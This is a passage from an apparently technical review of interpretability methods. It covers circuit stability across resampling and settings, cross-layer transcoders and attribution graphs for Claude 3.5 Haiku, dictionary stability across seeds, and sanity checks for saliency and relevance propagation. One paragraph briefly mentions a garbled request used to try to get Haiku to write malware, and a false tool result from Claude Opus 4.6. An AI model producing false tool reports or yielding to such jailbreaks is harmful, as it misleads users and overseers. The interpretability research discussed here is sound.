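The average under resampling is only 0.43 here. Of the eight combinations with a reported figure across all three tasks, only GPT-2 small on the verb task passed the proposed threshold of 0.8 under resampling. Every resample for that combination gave the same circuit.

Resampling one dataset changed the circuit more than replacing the dataset did, which is odd because two new datasets should differ from each other about as much as two bootstrap resamples of the same size. Llama-3.2-1B's circuits for names also disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the resampling test, but on 15% with new datasets. Something else probably changed between the tests, such as the size of the datasets or the circuits. So I wouldn't conclude from these figures that circuits are more sensitive to the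 sample than to the wording, although Méloux and colleagues lean that way.

### Changing the settings

Changing the method's settings produced the largest disagreements. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which differed in how they estimated scores, whether they combined the scores by sum or median, and what they substituted for a connection's value. They then compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. One circuit had an index of 0.086 on the years task, and another had an index of 0.071 on the names task.

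These circuits had only 3 to 33 connections. The overlap of 0.086 comes from circuits of 10 and 28 connections that share three, and the overlap of 0.071 from circuits of 9 and 6 that share one. The names circuits also disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. A mismatch between two circuits that both fail at the task is weak evidence of how much good circuits vary. The years result is more worrying, because both circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts.

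The results for GPT-2 small are more encouraging. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the years task and produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most common connection appeared in 91.5%. The settings mostly changed which of a few hundred connections were included, so even two circuits with a low Jaccard index can draw on the same small set.

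### Comparing rankings without a cutoff

One response is to skip the cutoff and compare all the scores. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) did this for addition in Gemma-2-2B, which has over 79,000 connections. Sun split the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and scored every connection on each subtask.

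When Sun linked every pair of subtasks whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.4, all 64 formed a single group. At a threshold of 0.6, they split into about five groups, with problems that had a longer first number separated from those that had a longer second number. Accuracy also differed between these two kinds of problem. Swapping the two numbers could change it by more than 20 points, even though the answer stays the same.

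If the model adds "8 digits + 2 digits" differently from "2 digits + 8 digits", an attribution should change between them, and this instability is informative. Rank correlation is also an imperfect measure because it counts a swap between two negligible connections as much as a swap between two important ones, and most of the 79,000 connections are presumably negligible.

### When the sentence pattern changes

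The paraphrase results from Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuits mostly stay the same when a prompt is reworded. Wu and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they used conductance to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-task prompts, written in many different templates. The prompts fell into two groups of templates, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits in different groups.

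Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, so each circuit is a compromise between many prompts, and rewording the dataset may change it only a little. Wu and colleagues did not average the scores, so differences between prompts remained fully visible. The clearest split was also on the verb task, the only task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase.

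The templates also differ in more than phrasing, because the word that the corrupted prompt changes is in different positions. After "The teacher next to the parents", the verb has to agree with "teacher", which the corrupted prompt changes to "teachers". An attention head must carry that information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the verb. In "The teachers said the parent", the changed word is the last one, so the information is already there. Patching should therefore find different connections in the two cases, which may account for much of the split between the groups.

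The split was also less extreme in two ordinary models trained on code, where circuits for different templates had an average index of 0.37 to 0.42 on two tasks. Random circuits of that size would score about 0.03.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because a task can appear in endless templates. One solution they suggest is to define a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would help predict where an intervention will work, but it would also make every task's circuit stable by definition.

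In their most striking example, a circuit seemed to do the reverse of its job. It supported a plural verb on the prompt where they found it, which was about senators watching television. They then applied it to a prompt about teachers and parents, where the full model favoured the plural by 12 percentage points, and the circuit favoured the singular by 22. However, everything outside the circuit keeps its value from the singular version of the prompt, so a circuit that carried no information would probably also favour the singular. The result may therefore be a failure to transfer rather than a reversal. The circuit from the teachers prompt worked fairly well on the senators prompt, giving the plural a lead of 26 points, compared with 35 for the full model. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.13.

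### Different connections, same behaviour

Because that swap succeeded, overlap may be the wrong thing to measure. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by keeping the pattern of the prompt fixed and changing only how common its words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth, ten more, and then the first five again, so the correct next word is the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of them, which made five conditions. The researchers ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models and found 75 circuits.

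They searched with ACDC, a method that tries removing connections one at a time and makes a removal permanent if it changes the output by less than a set threshold. Earlier removals stay in place during each test. In the toy network, removing A makes B essential, so ACDC would keep B, whereas testing each separately gives both a score of zero, which would lead a researcher to drop both. This may be one reason ACDC's circuits worked much better here. In the four larger models, they recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%. Another reason, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, is that ranking connections independently can leave them in disconnected pieces.

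Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Repeated searches within one band produced circuits that overlapped only slightly more, by 0.01 to 0.03. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the data from another search in the same band, average accuracy stayed within 2% of what it had been.

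In the largest model, the connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy. In all four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. So there is a common mechanism, but keeping only the connections found in every condition misses much of it.

Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They added to the universal core the connections that were "specific" to one band, and in the largest model this raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and by 73 on the others. The added set probably included everything outside the core, because the gain equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. If so, many of these connections were shared between bands, although they are described as found in a single condition, and that would explain why they helped on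 every band.

The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. When they repeated the study on a verb-agreement task, the difference reversed in four of the five models, which suggests it isn't a general effect of word frequency.

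A finding of "no real difference" is convincing only if the tests could have detected one. To check that they could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The opening symbol determined whether the network had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a table it had memorised. They first ablated groups of components to confirm that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The circuits ACDC found for the two rules had an index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. A circuit for one rule scored 58% on the other, where guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, and adding its special connections to the shared core gave no benefit.

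This control makes the main result much more credible, although two rules carried out by different kinds of component are about as easy to separate as rules can be. The study of templates needs a similar control, because low overlap between two templates' circuits could mean two mechanisms or one mechanism found twice. Testing each circuit on the other template's prompts would help to decide which.

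### How to grade a circuit

Whether circuits count as interchangeable depends on how researchers score them, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned in 2024 that these scores are not robust. The usual faithfulness score measures what we have called sufficiency. It is the change in the circuit's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, divided by the change in the full model's output.

Suppose the full model's output changes by 10 on one pair of prompts and by 0.1 on another, while the circuit's changes by 9 and 1.1. The circuit is off by 1 both times, but the ratios of its change to the model's are 0.9 and 11. Averaging the ratios' distances from 1 gives an error of 5.05, while adding up the changes before dividing gives 10.1/10.1, a perfect score. Wu and colleagues prefer adding first, because otherwise a few prompts with tiny changes dominate the score. In one such case, the error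 was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections and rose to around 80 when they added more. But adding first lets errors in opposite directions cancel, as they do here. The absolute error in logits avoids both problems, and papers could easily report it alongside the ratio.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections the test leaves intact. An edge-level test keeps only the connections in the circuit, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their universal core both ways, source-level accuracy was higher by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. In the largest model, the source-level test made a core that could barely do the task appear almost complete.

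The replacement value has a similar influence. The full circuits of the three largest models scored between 88% and 96% when the other connections carried values from corrupted prompts, but fell to near chance when those connections carried zeros. Two papers can therefore report very different scores for the same circuit even if neither contains a mistake.

### A certificate of stability

Anyone who still wants a single list of connections could keep only those that survive many repetitions. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this into a guarantee. They delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, run an existing discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A connection enters the circuit only if the runs show, with high statistical confidence, that the method selects it more than a share $\tau$ of the time. Connections with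 mixed results stay out. The procedure closely resembles stability selection, but its guarantee is about changes to the dataset. Adding, removing or replacing up to $r$ examples cannot overturn a decision, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p = 0.99$, $r$ is 50. An edited example can affect a run only if it is not deleted, and all 50 edited examples are deleted in $0.99^{50}$, or 60.5%, of runs. Those runs give the same circuit as before, so the share of runs that select a connection can fall by at most 39.5 points. Any connection that was selected in more than 90% of runs is therefore still selected in a majority.

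In their theorem, Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same, but they prove only that a connection's share stays above one half. If a connection starts at 95%, 50 edits could lower its share to 55.5%, which is still a majority but below the 90% needed to enter the circuit. Rerunning the whole procedure on the edited dataset could therefore leave the connection out.

The large radius also comes from giving each run almost no data. Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts for each language task, so deleting each prompt with 99% probability leaves one on average and none in 37% of runs. If these empty runs selected nothing, no connection could be selected in 90% of runs. The software must handle empty runs in some other way, and whether the guarantee holds depends on how it does so.

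Even a perfect certificate would cover only small edits to the dataset. A radius of 50 doesn't cover paraphrasing all 100 prompts, and the theorem doesn't apply to a different corruption, a different scoring method or a retrained network. Like the constant attribution in our toy example, a discovery method that always returned the same circuit would pass at any radius.

The certified circuits did well in practice. For GPT-2 small on the names task, the certified circuit matched the full model's 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the connections, while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 30%. On the years task, it needed 1% instead of 4%. Interchangeable connections could have split the runs between them and missed the threshold, as in stability selection. The certified circuits seem to have kept enough connections on these tasks, although the weak universal core in the largest Pythia model shows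 that a strict rule can discard a lot.

The results on images are less convincing than they look. On a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full model. But Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on pictures of that class, so a "crocodile" circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%. A circuit that reproduced the full model's decisions would score about 7%. The high accuracy suggests that removing the rest of the network biases the circuit towards one class, which doesn't help explain why the full network got the pictures wrong.

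Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds, which control which examples get deleted, and found an average overlap of 0.97. This shows that 1,000 runs are enough to make the vote stable, but they used the same network each time, so they didn't test the effect of retraining.

### Training the network again

Refitting MKL on new data produces a new classifier, so the closest parallel is to retrain the same architecture and look for the circuit in each copy. The control experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues offers some evidence from ten transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Seven of them learned both rules, with at least 99% accuracy on each. In one of these seven, however, the rules did not depend on separate groups of components in the way the ablation test required, so high accuracy on both rules did not guarantee the same internal organization.

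In the other six networks, the overlap between the circuits for the two rules was consistent, averaging 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.04. But Bayat Makou and colleagues had selected these networks for having the same division of labour, and they compared circuits within each network, not between networks.

Circuits are harder to compare between networks than MKL kernel weights are, because attention heads have no fixed identity. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, changes only their labels. Two networks that work identically could therefore have circuits with a Jaccard index near zero until someone matches their heads by function. A kernel for a particular gene set, by contrast, is the same kernel in every fit, which is how Manica and colleagues could correlate its weight across groups of patients. Layers have a fixed order, so their scores can also be compared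 directly, as with the layer weights that changed from run to run in Xiao and Vu's detectors.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed circuits through training and across Pythia models of different sizes. The components changed, but the algorithm they carried out stayed much the same. If this also holds when a model is retrained from a different seed, a finding such as "some heads copy the name that hasn't been repeated" could still apply, but researchers would have to identify those heads again.

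## Attribution graphs built from learned features

A circuit made of heads and connections shows where a computation happens but not what is being computed, because one MLP block takes part in a huge number of unrelated behaviours and even a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers therefore trace decisions through learned features. These are patterns of activity, found by a second network, that often match a recognisable concept such as Texas. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

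### A sparse imitation of the MLP blocks

The second network is a transcoder. It receives the same input as an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output, using far more features than the block has neurons but keeping nearly all of them at zero on any given token. Usually each layer has its own transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{k}$ lists the feature activations at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

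$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on active features. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Its normalised error was 21.7%.

Swapping these predictions in for every MLP block gives a complete substitute model. Ameisen and colleagues found that a substitute for a smaller, 18-layer research model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so easy predictions didn't inflate the figure. With a mismatch on half the prompts, the substitute can't explain individual answers without some correction.

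### Making the imitation exact for one prompt

The correction applies to a single prompt:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns (how much weight each head puts on each position) and its normalisation scales.
2. Run the substitute with these held fixed.
3. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the predicted one.

The substitute matches the original's output exactly on this prompt only because the error terms correct the difference. If an MLP block outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error term is 3. On another prompt the block might output 4 and the transcoder predict 6, and adding the old error term would give 9 instead of 4. A perfect match on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the two models work the same way.

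Holding attention and normalisation fixed also makes the links between features linear. Before its activation threshold, the input to feature $t$ is a sum over everything earlier that feeds it:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3 to $t$. The prompt's tokens and the error terms contribute in the same way, and logits can be split into contributions just as features can. Each term is a direct effect, but the source's activation can be split in turn, step by step back to the prompt. Error terms have no inputs, so the trace stops when it reaches one.

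Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes and then group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both the Texas features and the capital-naming features then activate features that promote "Austin". Beside this two-step path, the graph contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, as would be expected if the model had simply memorised the link.

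The account so far describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. They suppressed groups of features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

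The prompt, the answer, the attention patterns and the responses to these interventions are Haiku's. The features come from the substitute model, and people chose the groups and names, such as "Texas". The links depend on both models, since they run through Haiku's residual stream and attention heads but begin and end at directions the transcoder learned.

### How much the interventions confirm

Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers set the MLP outputs by hand up to a chosen layer and let the model recompute only what comes after it. They also kept attention fixed. Under these conditions, a direct link from one feature to the next is almost bound to show up, because the experiment repeats the arithmetic that produced the link. If the graph has A activating B and B activating C, suppressing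 A will weaken B in any case, so the real test is whether C also weakens.

The change to "Sacramento" is therefore more persuasive than the weakening of the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues also settled their groups and labels before measuring the effects. But the suppressed features took values they never have in normal operation. Ameisen and colleagues also say they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. As with the directions that Makelov and colleagues studied, changing an answer through a feature doesn't prove that the model normally uses that feature.

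In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, though part of this must also be automatic. They also made the same change in the original model and in the local substitute. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The largest dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs better.

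They suspect the fixed normalisation explains why the responses differ so much in size. That fits Rushing and Nanda's finding that rescaling makes up for part of a removed head's effect, because a model with fixed scales cannot reproduce this compensation.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight on "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter.

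### Two scores for the missing part

Ameisen and colleagues use two measures of how much a graph depends on its error terms. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens.

Suppose the answer depends on feature B, B depends on feature A, and A depends on a token. The answer, B and A each get 20% of their input from an error term. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, because each step back from the answer loses a fifth of the remaining influence to error.

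On one prompt chosen as representative, the 18-layer model's cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The gap in replacement probably comes mostly from shorter paths. In another example, the average path from token to answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. If each step loses the share missing from the completeness score, a 20% loss at each of 2.3 steps leaves 0.60 and a 22% loss at each of 3.7 steps leaves 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores. This rough calculation shows that leaving out steps can raise a dictionary's replacement score, whether or not the original model takes those steps.

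Neither score measures whether the features match the original's mechanism. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind describes an attempt to train transcoders so that the full substitute's predictions came closer to GPT-2's. The divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but so did the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores are higher than in Anthropic's example, but the models and prompts differ.

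### Steps that the imitation skips

The training penalty gives cross-layer transcoders a reason to skip steps. For each active feature it is

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\,\|W_i\|\,a_i\big)$$

where $W_i$ consists of all the feature's output vectors joined end to end. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 4. It is cheaper to let an early feature write the later results in advance, much as the group lasso makes it cheap to use more of a group that is already active.

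*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates the problem in a small logic network with a known mechanism. The transcoder can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations that gives the same results. Ameisen and colleagues had described a similar risk. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that kept reinforcing each other, while the cross-layer graph reduced a chain of seven Copenhagen features to features in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it omits the loop if the original model has one.

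The shortcut from Dallas to Austin could therefore be part of Haiku's computation or an artifact of the transcoder. The joint review reports that graphs for Gemma-2-2B also contained both the Texas step and the shortcut, which makes it less likely that either is specific to one dictionary.

A transcoder can also learn a mechanism that the original network doesn't use. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies a network that computes absolute values and treats every input alike. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, because using one feature for a common input keeps the activations sparse. Olah largely removed this feature by also training the transcoder to match the original network's Jacobian, which records how much each output changes per small change in each input. He presents this result as preliminary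 and doesn't expect a perfect Jacobian match to be desirable in large models.

### What fixed attention leaves out

A graph with fixed attention shows what an attention head copied but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it omits the important fact that the model attended there because the previous word was "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt without showing how the model determined that option B was correct. The researchers say this makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

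The same problem would arise in the Mary and John task. The steering heads change where the copying heads attend, so a graph that treats attention patterns as fixed would show Mary's name being copied but leave out the steering heads' effect.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extends the method by explaining attention patterns through pairs of features and adding these to the graph. The original graphs also omit inactive features. For example, Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. The original type of graph doesn't show this suppression when the model answers a question about a famous person, although the suppression may be what allowed it to answer.

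These gaps matter when laboratories examine new models for dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic used attributions to explain the false tool result from Claude Opus 4.6, it started from a specific wrong answer, which is easier than searching for unknown problems. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss safety-relevant computation, so failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. In one attempt to use a garbled request to get Haiku to write malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, and the graph couldn't explain why Haiku refused.

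### Training the dictionary again

An attribution graph depends on its dictionary, the set of features that training happened to find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders but reconstruct a layer's activations instead of predicting an output from an input. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only about 30% of their features.

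In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did the same with single-layer transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a feature whose input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. Some shared features nearly coincided with a single neuron of the original MLP block.

| Features in the dictionary | Shared between seeds | Shared and matching a neuron | Shared features' part of all activations |
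|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times as large roughly doubled the number of shared features, but the fraction of the dictionary that recurred fell from about 30% to 2%. The neuron-like features also account for nearly all the agreement with the original MLP's Jacobian. In the Gemma transcoder examined, the cosine with that Jacobian was about 0.3 both for all features together and for the neuron-like ones alone, and 0.05 for the rest.

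Seeds therefore affect most features, but perhaps not the ones that matter most to the computation. The experiment covers one layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have only preliminary results for cross-layer transcoders. With a different activation function, they found many recurring features that didn't match a neuron.

Feature stability also depends on sparsity. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable across seeds when 64 could be active at once, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. Statistics from a single run predicted which features would recur with an AUC of 0.869, so researchers could flag doubtful features in a graph without retraining the autoencoder.

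*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that unstable features lie in regions of activation space that do recur, and that each feature has little effect on the model by itself. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found a similar contrast when it kept the same dictionary and drew new example prompts. The connections in its circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks, while the average directions computed from those circuits had cosines of 0.97 and 0.90. That comparison used only two draws, and averaging many features hides differences between them.

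### Is a dictionary another atlas?

Schrouff and colleagues got different maps of the same brain from different atlases, and dictionary size has a similar effect. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specialised as the dictionary grew. A small dictionary might give one important feature where a large one gives several weaker ones.

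A transcoder's initialization can also determine which features it learns. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's features at the directions of real neurons, 92% of the features ended up resembling a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. The neuron-based version reached the same loss faster. As with kernel weights, the quality of the fit doesn't determine which description is right. But neurons aren't an obvious replacement for features. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder had a feature that responded to the phrase, while the original model had almost no neurons that did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such features or the transcoder adds them.

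Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the units are partly a matter of choice. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand, and suggest dictionaries with several levels of detail as a better solution. Olah worries more that a transcoder will describe the wrong mechanism, which would defeat the purpose of the method, than that it will describe the right one with awkward units. Awkward units make the graph harder to understand, but researchers can still learn true things from it.

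The distinction is useful, but it only answers the objection if different dictionaries lead to the same predictions about the original model. Researchers could check this by retraining the transcoder, regrouping the features without looking at the first graph, and repeating the interventions. If swapping the new Texas group for a California group also produced "Sacramento", the change in individual features would matter much less.

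## Tests on random networks and on networks whose mechanism is known

Repeating an analysis with new prompts or a new dictionary shows whether researchers get the same answer twice, but not whether the answer is right. Two kinds of network help researchers check whether it is right. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism they find in it is a mistake. When a network was built to work in a particular way, they can compare their answer with the known mechanism.

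Researchers first used random networks to test methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. One such method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), also scores every unit and layer between the output and the pixels.

### Passing a score back through the layers

LRP starts with the output, such as a logit of 4, and calls this number relevance. Each unit's relevance is then divided among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If unit $j$ has activation $h_j$ and its connection to unit $i$ has weight $w_{ij}$, its relevance is

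$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{w_{ij}\,h_j}{\sum_k w_{ik}\,h_k}\,R_i$$

The fractions for each unit $i$ add up to 1, so every layer has the same total. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) calls this a conservation law.

Suppose two hidden units produce the logit of 4. The first has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, so it contributes 6. The second has an activation of 1 and a weight of −2, so it contributes −2. Their relevances are 4 × 6/4 = 6 and 4 × (−2)/4 = −2, which add up to 4. An input that supplied three quarters of the first unit's activation would receive 4.5 of that unit's 6 units of relevance.

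Conservation requires only that the scores a unit passes back add up to its relevance, so individual scores can still be very large. If two contributions are 5 and −4.9, a unit with a relevance of 1 passes back 50 and −49. Some versions avoid this by dropping negative contributions, which is called the $z^+$ rule. In the example with a logit of 4, this rule gives all 4 to the first unit and 0 to the second. The scores still add up to 4, but they no longer show that the second unit lowered the logit.

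### Randomising the layers one after another

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for maps of important pixels. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values one layer at a time, from last to first, until every layer was random, and recomputed the map after each step. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same can't explain how the trained network decided.

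Maps of plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network at all. (A later study found a bug that had exaggerated the result for the early layers.)

Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, pass or fail depending on whether the researcher discards the signs of the scores. The outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs were scrambled, and with signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once.

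### Why some rules lose the last layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several versions of LRP also fail, and proved why this happens for the $z^+$ rule. Under this rule, each step back multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix that turns every starting point into the same pattern.

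This happens even with two units per layer. Suppose that at every layer, the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. If all the relevance starts on the first unit, the first unit's share is 70% after one layer, 61% after two and 57.2% after five. If it all starts on the second unit, the first unit's share is 40%, 52% and 57.0% after the same numbers of layers. After five layers, the scores hardly depend on which output they were supposed to explain.

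In VGG-16, an image classifier, the $z^+$ rule gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture. Negative entries can prevent this convergence. The basic LRP rule keeps them, and it didn't converge. In a common type of network, it gives the same result as gradient times input. DeepLIFT, a related method that lets positive and negative scores affect each other, didn't converge either. All the other modified rules that Sixt and colleagues tested converged, including a popular mixture that uses the basic rule only in the last layers.

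### Does the test itself mislead?

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to the randomisation test. Binder and most of the co-authors helped invent LRP, so they have a stake, but their arguments don't depend on that stake.

One argument is that random noise does very well on the test, because maps score better the more they change, and a map of fresh noise changes about as much as a map can. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they passed.

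Randomising a layer may also change the network less than it seems to. Many image classifiers have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it much as the residual stream does. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its logits still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a faithful map should not have changed much either. Even without skip connections, strongly active units tend to dominate the output of the random layers above them. Binder and colleagues consider two groups with the same number of units, one at least five times as active as the other. They prove that when the more active group contributes positively to a random neuron, the less active group outweighs that contribution at most about 6% of the time.

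Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a direct check of faithfulness, in which they blurred the image regions with the highest scores and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did clearly better than the gradient methods on this check, whereas the randomisation test had ranked them the other way round. They admit that blurring is flawed too, because it produces images unlike those the network was trained on. They conclude that the randomisation test can be used to check whether a map depends on the weights at all, but not to rank the methods that pass.

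That seems right, but it doesn't defend the $z^+$ rule against Sixt and colleagues' proof, which doesn't rely on comparing maps before and after randomisation. A method that gives the same map for a cat and a dog can't explain why the network chose one of them. The blurring test could easily miss this problem because most pictures in the standard datasets contain one object, and blurring it lowers the network's confidence whichever class the map was for. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests reconciling the findings by treating these maps as representations of the input information that the network used, not as scores of how much each input mattered.

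### Relevance in transformers

Transformers need extra rules, because attention, normalisation and gates all multiply quantities that depend on the same input. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ones. These rules treat attention weights, normalisation scales and the nonlinear part of each activation function as constants, and they halve the relevance wherever a gate multiplies two quantities. Fixing the normalisation scale and halving at gates are also two of the three changes that GIM makes to gradients.

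RelP uses these rules in place of the gradient in the fast estimate of activation patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and the ordinary gradient estimate with actual patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.006 for the gradient estimate and 0.956 for RelP. Both methods need the same number of passes through the model.

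The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, possibly because the rules hold attention weights constant. As in the original attribution graphs, this stops relevance from propagating along the path that determines where a head attends.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, present LTP, a method that carries the unembedding's vector for the answer back through the network, so that every component can be scored against a version of the answer translated to its own layer. At each attention head, LTP gives half of the weight to the information being copied and half to the queries and keys that determine where the head attends. It takes one forward and one backward pass and needs no second prompt. On a set of long passages, it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching.

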